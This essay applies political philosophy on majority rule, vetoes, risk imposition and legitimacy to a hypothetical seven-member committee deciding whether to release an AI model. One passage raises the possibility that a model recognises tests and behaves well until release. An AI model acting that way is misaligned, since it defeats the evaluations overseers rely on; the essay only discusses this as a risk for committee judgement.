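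The opposing tradition starts from unanimity. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat the cost of reaching agreement as the only rational economic justification for accepting anything less. If bargaining were free, nobody would have to accept a collective decision she hadn't agreed to. Rae, quoted by Goodin and List, answers that inaction is also a collective decision. If every outcome needed unanimous consent, a group could have "refused to change policy and refused to keep it the same".

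Rae's answer applies to a release committee too. When one member blocks a model, the other six have to live with a result they didn't consent to. But the complaint about powerful groups is weaker here than in politics. The company is usually the most powerful party with an interest in the decision, and it wants change because it earns money from a release. The status quo mainly benefits the people the model might harm, along with rival companies. A rule that favours the status quo could therefore restrain the company, although it would also do so when the model was safe and useful.

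### Appointed experts

Waldron himself has doubted whether the case for majority decision extends to every body that votes. The US Supreme Court can settle a question about rights by five votes to four, and Waldron observes in *Five to Four* (2014) that scholars have written very little about why. People usually defend majority decision as efficient, as a way of finding the best answer, or as a form of respect for political equality, and he finds it hard to see how these defences apply to courts. Double Aspect's *In Defence of Judicial Majorities* (2015), a reply to Waldron, notes that a couple of American states require a supermajority of their supreme court to strike down a statute.

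Political equality is an awkward argument for majority rule in courts because judges have no personal claim to a share of power over other people's lives. They hold their votes for the benefit of the public and the people who bring cases. Orentlicher (2020), in *Judicial Consensus*, argues that the Supreme Court should decide unanimously, partly on the ground that majority voting on an appellate court violates due process. That would put fairness towards the people in a case ahead of equality among the judges. But if the judges can't agree, one side still wins by default.

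Members of a safety committee are in much the same position as judges. A citizen who loses a vote about a new school may lose something she had good reason to want for her family, but a committee member who loses a vote about a model has no comparable stake. If her colleagues were right that the model was safe, she should be glad they won. Rae's count of defeats therefore matters less when members care more about reaching the right answer than about getting their own way.

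The argument from respect is still partly right. A rule that discounted the public's representative for no good reason would insult her, whether or not she had a personal stake in the release. It is also reasonable to count votes equally among experts. Schwartzberg traces the practice of counting votes to elites who were thought to have superior judgement, at a time when ordinary people could only shout their approval.

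On a committee of specialists, however, there are good reasons not to presume that every judgement is equally good. The company appointed the seven members because they know different things. Goodin and List, in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006), defend May's conditions for ordinary elections but accept that some expert panels may have legitimate reasons to treat voters differently. Giving the biological weapons specialist more say over biological risks needn't insult the lawyer. This supports a designated veto, but not a veto for every member, which would let the lawyer block a release on biological grounds as easily as the specialist could.

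The people a release could help or harm have no vote. Four company employees who outvote three colleagues have no mandate from the public, and most of the people affected might side with the three. A lone objector has no public mandate either. Requiring unanimity would let the public's representative block a release, but it would give the same power to the engineer who runs the company's services. Neither rule gives outsiders an equal say, so anyone who defends either rule has to show that it serves outsiders well.

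### Justifying a bias towards caution

If a wrongful approval is much worse than a wrongful block, a neutral rule may be the wrong one. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* makes this reply to May's theorem in defence of a three-fifths requirement for new public spending. Such a rule favours not spending, but that only means the bias needs a justification. Schwartzberg also accepts that a bias can be warranted, as it is for juries. Goodin and List place the burden of proof on whoever wants the bias, and ask them to justify its strength as well as its direction.

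The strength of a veto's bias toward blocking is harder to justify. Under Rae's assumptions, a member who minds an unwanted release twice as much as an unwanted block should choose a quota of five rather than unanimity. A company that says "safety comes first" has explained why it favors blocking, but not why it gives every member a veto.

The committee could also be cautious without raising its quota. The company could ask members whether the probability that the model is unsafe is below 10 per cent, the cut-off for a ratio of nine to one, and let the majority decide. Every judgement would count equally, and the low threshold would provide the caution. A six-vote quota would add further caution, so anyone who wants both has to explain why the threshold isn't enough, perhaps because commercial pressure makes members underestimate risks.

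The justification must also be one the losers could accept. The five members overruled by two might accept that some releases can't be undone and that waiting a month does little harm. The people who would have used the model may find this less convincing. If the model could help doctors in clinics without specialists recognise a rare disease, for example, blocking it would leave undiagnosed some patients who would otherwise have been treated. Their loss counts as much as that of the victims of a dangerous release, even though they are harder to identify and most will never learn that a vote affected them.

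What these patients could reasonably accept depends on whether the company could reverse the release. If it plans to publish the model's weights, it can tell them that a mistake would be permanent. That reason is much weaker if the company could withdraw the model. A company that set the same high quota for both kinds of release would owe the patients a different reason.

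## Whom does a minority veto protect?

When four members of the committee approve a model over the objections of three, two groups can claim to be a minority in need of protection. One is the three members who objected. The other is the people the model would hurt if those members are right, such as patients in a hospital whose computers the model helps someone attack. A veto gives power to the objecting members, and it protects people outside the committee only if the members use it for them.

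In politics, the people who lose a vote are often the ones it affects most. If a religious community elects a tenth of a parliament and loses a vote on its schools, its own children bear the result. Most classical arguments for protecting minorities are about such cases. They may not apply to a committee member who has lost a vote but will suffer no more than anyone else if the release goes wrong.

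### Majorities that judge their own cause

Madison, in *The Federalist 10* (1787), defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, whose shared passion or interest sets them against other people's rights or the good of the community. He worried less about minority factions because the majority could defeat them by "regular vote", whereas a majority faction could use the vote to take what it wanted. When a legislature sets taxes, he observed, the larger party saves every shilling that it shifts onto the smaller.

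Madison's underlying objection was that nobody should judge their own cause. A safety dissenter lacks the claim of his overtaxed minority because her colleagues have taken nothing from her. People outside the company may have a similar claim, though. If the four members who approve a release own shares that will rise with the launch, they are judging their own cause while the public bears the risk.

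Madison's remedy was a large republic with so many different interests that a majority would rarely share one, not a veto. A committee of seven drawn mostly from one company lacks that variety, so his reasoning suggests appointing people with other interests before changing the number of votes required. Madison also relied on majority votes to defeat minority factions, and a veto would remove that protection. If a member with a stake in a rival company blocked a release, her six colleagues couldn't outvote her. In *The Federalist 58*, he objected that requiring more than a majority for decisions would transfer power to the minority.

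Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1835), asked where a person wronged by the majority could turn in the United States, when public opinion, the legislature, the executive and the jury all answered to the majority. He feared the majority's power over thought as much as its laws. John Stuart Mill took up this concern in *On Liberty* (1859). Both wanted people to be free to think and live differently from their neighbours.

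A safety dissenter has a claim to say what she thinks, have it reach the people who decide, and keep her job. She can have all of that without the power to block a release. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill accepted that the majority must prevail when representatives vote, but asked that minorities have seats and a hearing. He also held that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others. That gives society a reason to restrain a company that endangers the public, but it doesn't settle how many votes a release should need.

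### A veto for each interest

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former US vice president, made a much stronger case for vetoes. In *Union and Liberty*, a collection that includes his *Disquisition on Government*, he started from the claim that people feel what affects them directly more than what affects others, so whoever governs will tend to use power for their own benefit. Elections only move that power to the majority, which has the same tendency. A written constitution doesn't prevent this, because the majority will interpret its limits loosely and the minority cannot enforce them. Calhoun concluded that each major interest must have "a negative on the others". He called the agreement of all the interests a concurrent majority, in contrast to a majority of the whole population.

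Calhoun wrote that if everyone had the same interests, voting alone would be enough, and people would only need to ask who was wisest and most capable. A minority veto would then be unnecessary. Committee members who all want to avoid a disaster, but disagree about what some test results mean, are close to that case. His argument for a veto is stronger if the company's profits conflict with the public's safety, but then the public needs the veto, not the engineer who runs the company's services.

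Calhoun used the example of juries to answer critics who said that a government full of vetoes would never act. Twelve people chosen almost at random must all agree, and they usually do, because the need to agree makes them willing to listen. He expected conflicting interests to reach agreement too, since they would all face anarchy if the government stopped working. A release committee lacks this pressure, because deadlock gives the objectors what they want, so only the supporters have a reason to compromise.

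Calhoun developed the theory to protect slavery, which he called a positive good in a speech excerpted in Teaching American History's *Slavery a Positive Good*. Whittington (2021) writes in *John C. Calhoun, Constitutionalism, and Slavery* that the minority Calhoun was so keen to defend was ultimately the slaveholders. A response published with Whittington's essay raises the question of why Calhoun saw white slaveholders, but not enslaved Black people, as a minority in need of protection. Part of the answer is that Calhoun, in his *Disquisition*, denied that all people are equally entitled to liberty.

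This history matters for any veto scheme because somebody has to decide which interests get a veto. *Calhoun's concurrent majority as a generality norm* treats the theory as a way to implement the economists James Buchanan and Roger Congleton's proposed norm against discriminatory politics. Even on that reading, the theory does not protect people whom the designers leave out. A company could give vetoes to its research, legal and product departments and say that this protects every interest, even though the people who might die in an epidemic would have no veto.

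### Lasting minorities

The political scientist Arend Lijphart defended a minority veto for a different reason. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he studied countries divided by religion or language, where the same community might lose every important vote. He recommended that the communities govern in coalition, share posts and money proportionally, run many of their own affairs, and each have a veto over matters vital to them. He recognised that a minority could abuse its veto, but expected communities to use theirs rarely, because frequent use would invite the others to do the same and because simply having a veto would make them feel secure.

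The cybersecurity specialist doesn't belong to a community of this kind. Her allies may change with each model, and her children won't lose their language if she is outvoted. Lijphart's reason for expecting restraint also applies poorly to the committee. If she blocks a release that the engineer wants, he can retaliate only by blocking other releases, most of which he probably wants too.

The legal scholar Lani Guinier was concerned with Black voters in the United States whom a white majority could outvote every time. In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), she argued that majority rule is fair when majorities shift, so that people who lose one vote can expect to win a later one. She illustrated the alternative with her young son's answer to a puzzle in a children's magazine, in which four children want to play tag and two want to play hide-and-seek. He said that they would play both, one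 after the other.

Safety dissenters can be a permanent minority. If the same four members always outvote the same three, the three never change the result. The committee can't solve this by letting the two sides take turns winning, because a model's safety doesn't depend on who won the last vote. Guinier also favoured cumulative voting, which lets people put several votes on the choice they care about most. The committee could adapt it by letting members save votes from routine releases for later decisions. Three objectors who cast two votes each would then defeat four supporters who cast one each, though the supporters could save votes too.

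### Protection by degrees

Recent mathematical work treats minority protection as a matter of degree. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how a group should decide which of several options are acceptable. They point out that a fixed quota does not protect a minority too small to block. They propose a rule that lets a minority block the options it finds worst, and more of them as the minority grows.

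A group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and the group is large enough. The group's size, divided by the number of voters who approve of the option, must be greater than the share of options that its members don't all prefer to the blocked one. That share includes the blocked option itself. Suppose the committee has four options: publish the model's weights, give the general public access through an interface, give access only to vetted users, or hold the model back. The objectors approve only of holding the model back, and they like the other options less the wider the access. Everyone else approves of all four.

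| Objectors out of seven | Options they can block |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Publishing the weights |
| 3 | Publishing the weights; general access |

With two objectors and five approvers, the ratio is two fifths. That is more than the one quarter needed to block the objectors' worst option, but less than the one half needed to block their second worst.

If the only options are to release the model or hold it back, the rule works much like a quota of five, in that it takes three objectors to block a release. But if three members object to release and the other four find holding the model back unacceptable, the rule rejects both options, so the committee still needs a default.

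Dong and colleagues tested several rules on data that included 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical question. In 50 cases, simple majority approval let through an answer that a united minority should have been able to block under a standard of proportional veto power. In 52 cases, a rule designed only to meet that standard accepted an answer that fewer than half of the people approved of. The combined rule made neither error, as its design guarantees. These results assume that people report their views truthfully.

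*k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) analyses a family of rules for choosing one winner, in which stronger minority protection weakens the guarantee on how well the winner suits voters overall. It represents how much a voter dislikes an outcome as a distance, and compares voters' total distance to the winner with the total for the best available option. With four options, the rule that protects minorities least guarantees a total at most three times the best, while the rule that protects them most guarantees at most seven times. With two options, even the strongest protection criterion requires only that an option most voters rank last does not win, which is majority rule.

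A minority veto protects only the people who vote. Dong and colleagues assume that a decision's legitimacy depends on how well it respects the input of the people it affects. A safety committee takes its input from seven appointees, so a rule that is fair to all seven may still leave out everyone else the decision affects.

### Choosing a quota by its costs

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock ask what quota a person would choose before knowing which decisions lie ahead. She faces two kinds of cost. The external cost is the harm she expects from measures other people adopt. It falls as the quota rises, because they need more people to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, since she can refuse. The cost of reaching a decision rises with the quota, and does so steeply near unanimity, where each remaining member can hold out for a better bargain. She should choose the quota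 that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

On this view, majority rule has no special status. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want a higher quota for decisions that could seriously harm them, and a lower one for routine matters. To see how the best quota changes with the severity of the harm, suppose an unsafe model gets through 8 per cent of the time with a quota of four, and each extra vote required halves this figure. The decision cost includes what people lose when the committee delays or blocks a safe model.

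| Votes needed to approve | Chance of unsafe release | Decision cost | Total if harm is 50 | Total if harm is 500 | Total if harm is 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 8% | 2 | 6 | 42 | 402 |
| 5 of 7 | 4% | 3 | 5 | 23 | 203 |
| 6 of 7 | 2% | 5 | 6 | 15 | 105 |
| 7 of 7 | 1% | 12 | 12.5 | 17 | 62 |

The best quota is five for the mildest harm, six when the harm is ten times as bad, and seven when it is a hundred times as bad. Irreversibility also favors a higher quota, because a mistake that the company can't undo keeps adding to the harm. So the argument supports a higher quota for releases that could cause severe, permanent harm, but it doesn't support using the same quota for every release.

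But most of the people at risk from a model have no vote on it, unlike Buchanan and Tullock's chooser. Her external cost reaches zero under unanimity because she can veto whatever would hurt her. An outsider's external cost falls only if requiring more votes stops more dangerous models. If all seven members rely on the same flawed test, raising the quota from four to seven adds delay and no safety. Outsiders also bear part of the decision cost, since some of them would have benefited from a safe model. Their interests could therefore justify a high quota, but only with evidence about how the committee performs.

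### Objections to being put at risk

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to consider what outsiders could object to without giving them a vote. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. The test compares the heaviest burden that a principle permitting the act would place on any one person with the heaviest burden that a principle forbidding it would place on anyone else. If the first burden is heavier, the person who bears it can reasonably reject the principle that permits the act.

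Scanlon compares these burdens one person at a time and doesn't add them up. In his best-known example, Jones, a technician, is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however large the audience is, because no single viewer's disappointment compares with Jones's pain.

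Risk makes the test harder to apply, because nobody knows in advance who will be in Jones's position. Suppose 10 million people would use a model that saves each of them some time, but its bad medical advice will kill about one in a million. The release is wrong if we judge it after the outcome is known, because about ten people have died and the others would have lost only some convenience without the model. But it may be permissible if we judge it beforehand, when each user can weigh a one-in-a-million risk of death against her own small gain, because people often accept such odds to save time.

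Scanlon's book takes the later point of view. It doesn't discount a burden for being unlikely, though it accepts that a low probability can limit the precautions we owe one another. Critics replied that this view would rule out much of ordinary life, since air travel and building work predictably kill a few people for the moderate benefit of many.

Johann Frick defends the earlier point of view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a million children who will die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. About a thousand children would die with the second vaccine, yet every child's parents would have good reason to choose it. Frick argues that we can justify the second vaccine to each child, including those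 who go on to die.

Frick also requires that each stage of a plan be justifiable to everyone when it happens. So if monitoring shows that a model already in use is endangering the patients of one clinic, the company can't justify this to them by saying that their odds were good at launch.

The vaccine is easy to justify partly because the children who run the risk also get the benefit. A farmer who never uses an AI model could die in an epidemic that the model helped someone start. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others. Others may override that right if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but most people gain from a system that lets them all drive. To meet this standard, an AI company would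 have to show how the farmer gains, perhaps through better medicines, and that people like her don't bear most of the risk.

Comparing burdens one person at a time has a drawback for a committee concerned with catastrophe, because it ignores whether many deaths would happen together. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, a fault in one model gives each person an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Another model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic that would kill 10 million. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, so she has the same complaint before the outcome is known. Anyone who thinks the possible epidemic is worse needs a reason other than individual complaints. Frick accepts that justifiability to each person is only one part of morality.

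### From an objection to a veto

Even if the farmer could reasonably reject the release, it doesn't follow that the biological weapons specialist may block it on her behalf. Scanlon's test is about whether principles are justified, and it gives nobody the power to stop things. A person can object unreasonably, and a principle can be unjustified even if nobody has complained. The test is therefore quite different from a rule of unanimous consent, though both seem to let one person's objection decide.

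The test also requires comparing objections. A patient who would go undiagnosed without the model can object to blocking it, and her burden may be as heavy as the farmer's. A veto can enforce the farmer's objection to release but not the patient's objection to delay. To act for outsiders in Scanlon's sense, the specialist would have to consider both objections and conclude that the farmer's is stronger.

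She also has no mandate from the farmer. That needn't disqualify her, since doctors and guardians often act for people who can't speak for themselves. But they have duties to particular people and are accountable for how they carry them out. The other committee members also claim to act for the public when they vote for release. To justify her veto, there must be some reason to think she is more likely to be right than they are, such as her knowledge of the field or her freedom from commercial pressure.

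These conditions don't support letting every member veto a release on any ground. They offer more support for a veto that requires the objector to say who would be harmed, how severely, and why a narrower release wouldn't prevent the harm. Even then, Scanlon's test can't settle a dispute in which all the members agree that an epidemic would be intolerable but disagree about whether the model makes one more likely.

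### Jury votes in Louisiana

Criminal juries are a well-established case in which an outsider's claim justifies a member's veto. A juror who refuses to convict protects the defendant, who has no vote. The juror needn't share the defendant's interests or have his authorization. The veto is justified by the defendant's claim not to lose his liberty unless the proof satisfies every juror.

Louisiana weakened that veto for serious crimes in 1898, at a convention whose avowed purpose, according to one committee chairman, was to "establish the supremacy of the white race". According to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Senate had called a week before the convention for an investigation into whether the state was keeping Black people off juries. The delegates knew the Court would strike down an openly discriminatory rule, so they allowed juries to convict without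 being unanimous. The rule's wording was racially neutral, but a Louisiana court later found that its aim was to make Black jurors' service "meaningless". Oregon adopted a similar rule in the 1930s, which the Supreme Court linked to the rise of the Ku Klux Klan.

The new rule still counted every juror's vote equally, so it met May's condition of anonymity. But if a jury had only one or two Black members, the others could convict without them, which reduced those jurors' influence and the defendant's protection. A jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos by ten votes to two, which would have led to a mistrial in almost any other state, and he was sentenced to life without parole. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and held that the Constitution requires a unanimous verdict to convict anyone of a serious crime.

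The Court relied on what "trial by an impartial jury" meant when the states ratified the Sixth Amendment in 1791. It declined to weigh the advantages and drawbacks of unanimity, so the ruling isn't evidence that requiring unanimity improves a committee's decisions. A jury also differs from a release committee because criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than failing to convict a guilty one, whereas blocking a safe model can lead to deaths just as releasing a dangerous one can.

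Calhoun wanted a veto to protect slaveholders, and the Louisiana delegates removed one to preserve white rule. Whether a veto helps the weak depends on who holds it. A company could unintentionally make a member's vote count for little. If it appoints one representative of the public among seven members and requires six votes for approval, the other six can approve any release without her. The company could instead give only her a veto, but it could then choose a representative who was unlikely to use it.

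## What makes an approval legitimate when members disagree about the facts?

All seven members of the committee want to avoid a disaster. Four believe that the model's safeguards would stop a determined user from getting help with a biological weapon, and three believe they wouldn't. One side is wrong, unlike in a dispute about how a school should teach religion, where the two sides may want different things without either being wrong about any fact. If the four are wrong, people may die even though the vote was fair.

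Members can't judge an approval's legitimacy by whether the safeguards work, because that is what they disagree about. They need a reason to accept a decision that some of them think is mistaken. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, separates two parts of this problem. A state has authority if its commands create a moral duty to obey, and its commands are legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. For the committee, authority concerns whether the three who lost must go along with the release. Legitimacy concerns whether the company may carry it out even though the people it puts at risk never agreed to the committee's rule.

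### Disputed science as a public reason

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls used the term "burdens of judgement" for the reasons careful, sincere people go on disagreeing. Evidence can be complex and conflicting, people weigh it differently, concepts are vague, and each person's experience affects how they interpret what they see. Rawls was mainly concerned with disagreements about morality and religion, but people disagree about facts for the same reasons. A specialist who has investigated break-ins for ten years will probably interpret an odd test result differently from an engineer who has spent ten years keeping services running.

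Rawls argued that when citizens settle fundamental political questions, they should use what he called public reason, giving reasons that others could reasonably accept and leaving out those that depend on a particular religion or philosophy. For factual claims, they could rely on common sense and on "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". That limit would exclude much of what a safety committee needs to consider. Members agree that the model passed 300 tests but disagree about whether those tests would have revealed the danger. If they had to set aside everything in dispute, they would vote without considering the main risk.

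Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, similarly objects that a decision based only on shared beliefs is at best loosely connected to the correct one and may be catastrophic. *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (2016) examines several ways to justify Rawls's limit and concludes that Rawls cannot use any of them.

A looser standard requires only that a reason be accessible: other people can assess it by standards they share, even if it doesn't persuade them. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism’s Accessibility Requirement* argues that scientific reasons meet this standard more easily than they meet a requirement that everyone share the reason. The cybersecurity specialist's warning would qualify if her colleagues could examine her method and results, and so would the engineer's grounds for thinking the warning exaggerated. Contested findings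 can therefore count as public reasons, but since both sides may have them, the standard doesn't determine who should prevail.

Sometimes the two sides disagree about what counts as good evidence. *Social Epistemic Liberalism and the Problem of Deep Epistemic Disagreements* (Jønch-Clausen and Kappel, 2015) distinguishes formal norms, such as aiming at the truth and responding to evidence, from substantive norms, which specify what good evidence is. People can follow the same formal norms and still reach opposite conclusions. In the paper's example, Steve, an intelligent and devout believer, treats a holy book as strong evidence about the world. He gives reasons for his beliefs, but he can rationally doubt that debating people who reject his sources will bring him closer to the truth.

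A milder version could divide the committee. The engineer trusts only failures that testers have observed. The specialist in model behaviour also gives weight to theoretical arguments that a model could recognise a test and behave well until its release. Another clean test would reassure the engineer but not the specialist, who would expect a deceptive model to pass it.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher criticises people who trust a method in one field and reject it in a similar one. He might ask why the engineer accepts theoretical predictions about overloaded servers. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel reply that trusting the method in only one of the fields can be rational for someone who believes that the two differ. The engineer could point out that predictions about servers have a long record of success.

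### Kappel's five requirements

Kappel asks whether any standard can settle such disputes. He imagines a society of Affirmers, who believe a factual claim, and Deniers, who reject it. They share values and would choose the same policy if they agreed about the fact. They have debated it for a long time, and each side can explain how the other seems rational but is badly wrong.

A legitimate decision should reconcile people who disagree, and Kappel argues that it can do so only if it meets five requirements. People must be able to think a decision is legitimate but wrong. At least one option must qualify as legitimate. Both sides must be able to identify that option and agree that it qualifies. What makes the option legitimate must be connected to its being correct. Finally, people who believe it is legitimate must have some moral reason to comply. The table shows why he thinks the main candidates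 fail.

| Proposed basis for a legitimate decision | Kappel's objection |
|---|---|
| The truth | The two sides disagree about what is true |
| Any reasonable view of the evidence | Both sides may be reasonable, so no option stands out |
| Only the facts both sides accept | It leaves out the disputed fact that matters most |
| The majority's view of the facts | The minority will doubt that most voters are competent |
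| The experts' view | The two sides disagree about who the experts are |
| Whatever view elected politicians choose | It may be far from the truth |

The committee is in a better position than this divided society. Kappel accepts that deferring to experts can work when both sides recognise the same ones. The seven members probably accepted one another's credentials and the voting rule when they joined, so those who lose a vote have a reason to comply that most citizens lack. But this doesn't give outsiders a reason to comply, since they accepted neither, and it doesn't show whom to follow when the experts disagree.

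Kappel suggests that a society could use whichever standard comes closest to meeting the requirements, or treat legitimacy as a strong point in a decision's favour rather than a necessary condition. Otherwise, no policy would be permissible in the hardest disputes, which he calls absurd. His argument assumes that action and inaction need the same justification, partly because the realistic options in areas such as climate policy all involve coercion. That assumption is harder to accept for a release, because the company would impose a risk on outsiders that it wouldn't impose by waiting.

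### Fair procedures and reliable ones

Pure proceduralists avoid Kappel's problem by not requiring legitimacy to be connected to correctness. They hold that a decision is legitimate if the procedure was fair, a view that draws support from Waldron's and Christiano's arguments about equal respect. An outvoted specialist would then have no complaint about legitimacy if she had a chance to speak and her vote counted equally, even if her colleagues never opened her report.

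Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, objects that if only fairness mattered, a coin toss would do as well as a vote. Nobody can influence a coin toss, so it treats everyone equally, and it takes fewer resources. A vote takes account of people's opinions, and Estlund suggests we want this because we expect those opinions to be at least more intelligent than a coin toss. This is hard to deny for the committee, since the company appointed specialists for their judgement.

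Estlund rejects the inference that the most knowledgeable person should rule. He calls it the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A patient gives her doctor the right to operate by consenting, whatever the doctor knows. Few people have consented in politics, so he requires a justification for power to be acceptable to every qualified point of view. He leaves open exactly which views qualify, but he excludes crazy and vicious ones and includes many mistaken ones.

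Among the procedures that meet this condition, Estlund favours the one most likely to reach good decisions, and it must do better than chance. He calls this theory epistemic proceduralism. The procedure's decisions are binding, within limits, even when they are wrong. Estlund compares them to jury verdicts. A jailer may not free a properly convicted prisoner because he privately believes she is innocent, and a vigilante may not punish someone whom a jury has acquitted. Verdicts have this moral force partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion help juries reach the right answer, and it is hard to see why anyone should obey a jury that decided at random.

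On this theory, the outvoted specialist is free to keep believing that the release is dangerous. Estlund doesn't claim that a vote gives someone with better information much reason to change her mind. But she has a duty not to sabotage the launch. That duty depends on the committee having done its work, just as juries would lose their authority if jurors made little effort. If the company gave members only an hour to read 400 pages of results, she could argue that the vote doesn't bind her.

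Doing better than chance is a weak standard when danger is rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are unsafe. A committee that approves every model is right 95 times, while one that decides by coin toss is right about 50 times. But the first committee approves all five unsafe models, and the second approves only two or three. An adequate standard must count wrongful approvals and wrongful blocks separately. Kappel adds that a procedure only slightly better than random is not good enough if a much more reliable one is available. Under Estlund's theory, the choice between majority rule and a veto therefore depends on how well each performs.

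### Responding to the evidence

In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Peter argues that the legitimacy of a political decision depends both on respect for the citizens' will and on how the people deciding respond to evidence about what there is most reason to do. Her example is a democratically elected government that fails to protect its population from climate change. Such a government may have won a fair election and still have ignored what its scientists told it.

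According to Hollebrandse (2025), in *Democracy, Legitimacy and Expertise*, Peter gives priority to cognitive authority, the authority of someone with well-supported knowledge of what should be done. Her other ground of legitimacy, which concerns how a decision treats people who disagree, applies only where nobody has such authority. Such authority may usually be lacking. *Political legitimacy under epistemic constraints* holds that, given how much people typically know in politics, justifying a decision requires public reasons.

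The philosopher Joseph Raz held that one person has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying the first person's instructions than by relying on her own judgement. Stephen Darwall objects that expertise cannot be a basis for political authority, because he thinks such authority requires people to be accountable to one another. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, defends Raz against this objection. On Raz's view, the lawyer has reason to follow the biological weapons specialist on pathogens if the lawyer would make fewer mistakes that way. This adds to the case for giving the specialist a designated veto in her field.

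Suppose the specialist shows that testers never tried combining the model with a common laboratory tool, and that the combination defeats the safeguards. The other six approve the release without answering her. On Peter's account, the approval may lack legitimacy even though the vote was fair. If the six had repeated her experiment and found a plausible error, the evidence would no longer settle the question, and they would have a much better claim to decide it by a vote.

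The members may also disagree about whether the evidence is decisive, which raises Kappel's problem again. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, denies that people can always tell whether a decision or institution is legitimate. One of Brinkmann's arguments is that injustice can defeat legitimacy and can be hard to detect. An approval could therefore be illegitimate because managers had hidden a test result, even if no member could have known. But members still need something they can check before they vote, such as whether anyone has answered the specialist's main finding.

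### When colleagues disagree

Before the majority overrules the specialist, it should consider whether her dissent is evidence that the majority is wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where peers are people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each owes $43, and the other gets $45. Both usually get such sums right, so neither should stay confident merely because the answer is her own.

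Conciliatory views extend this lesson to other disagreements. Ranalli (2020), in *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview*, describes them as holding that even in disputes over fundamental principles, you should always give the other person's belief some weight and so become less confident in your own. Steadfast views hold that you may sometimes rationally keep your position. Thomas Kelly, who has defended a steadfast view, points out that if you have judged the evidence correctly and your peer has not, splitting the difference moves you away from what the evidence supports. But the person who misjudged the evidence may feel just as sure of having judged it correctly.

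The choice between these views can change the committee's decision. Suppose five members put the chance that a model is unsafe at 4 per cent, two put it at 40 per cent, and the committee has agreed to approve only below 10 per cent. If everyone is steadfast, the release gets five votes and passes under majority rule. If all seven treat one another as peers and adopt the average, their estimate becomes:

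(5 × 4 + 2 × 40) ÷ 7 ≈ 14.3 per cent

All seven should now vote against a release that five of them had supported.

The average exceeds 10 per cent even if the five don't treat the dissenters as equals, as long as each dissenter's estimate counts for more than half as much as a majority member's. To approve the release, the five would need a reason to think the two dissenters are much less reliable than themselves. Such a reason would be hard to find if one of the dissenters is the specialist in the field.

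The result also depends on how the members' estimates are combined. A chance of 4 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 24, and 40 per cent to odds of 2 to 3. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another standard method, gives about 8.4 per cent, which is low enough to approve. Both methods are misleading if the estimates aren't independent. If the five all took their figure from one test report, their agreement adds little to what the report showed.

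Under conciliation, unlike a veto, the result depends on how worried the dissenters are. If the two dissenters had put the chance at 20 per cent instead of 40, the simple average would have been about 8.6 per cent, and the release would have passed. Under a six-vote quota, the two could block it in either case.

Carlson argues that some political disagreements call for a change in confidence or belief, while others call for a policy response. The five could keep their 4 per cent estimate and still agree to release the model only to vetted users until someone has tested the dissenters' claim.

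### How much evidence is enough

Members who seem to disagree about a fact may instead disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Kappel notes that people can sincerely believe their dispute is factual when it is not. Richard Rudner's 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* explains how values enter factual judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

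Suppose two members both think there is a 15 per cent chance that a model is unsafe. One considers a wrongful approval four times as bad as a wrongful block, so she should approve any model whose risk is below 20 per cent. The other considers it nine times as bad, so her limit is 10 per cent. The first reports that the safeguards are adequate, and the second reports that they aren't. They agree about the risk but seem to disagree about the safeguards because they weigh the two errors differently. More testing will end the dispute only if it moves their shared estimate below 10 per cent or above 20 per cent.

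The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities and leave it to others to decide what to do. The committee could do this by asking its specialists for estimates and comparing them with a limit the company's directors had set in advance. That would at least show which kind of disagreement the members had. But Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence for that number is good enough.

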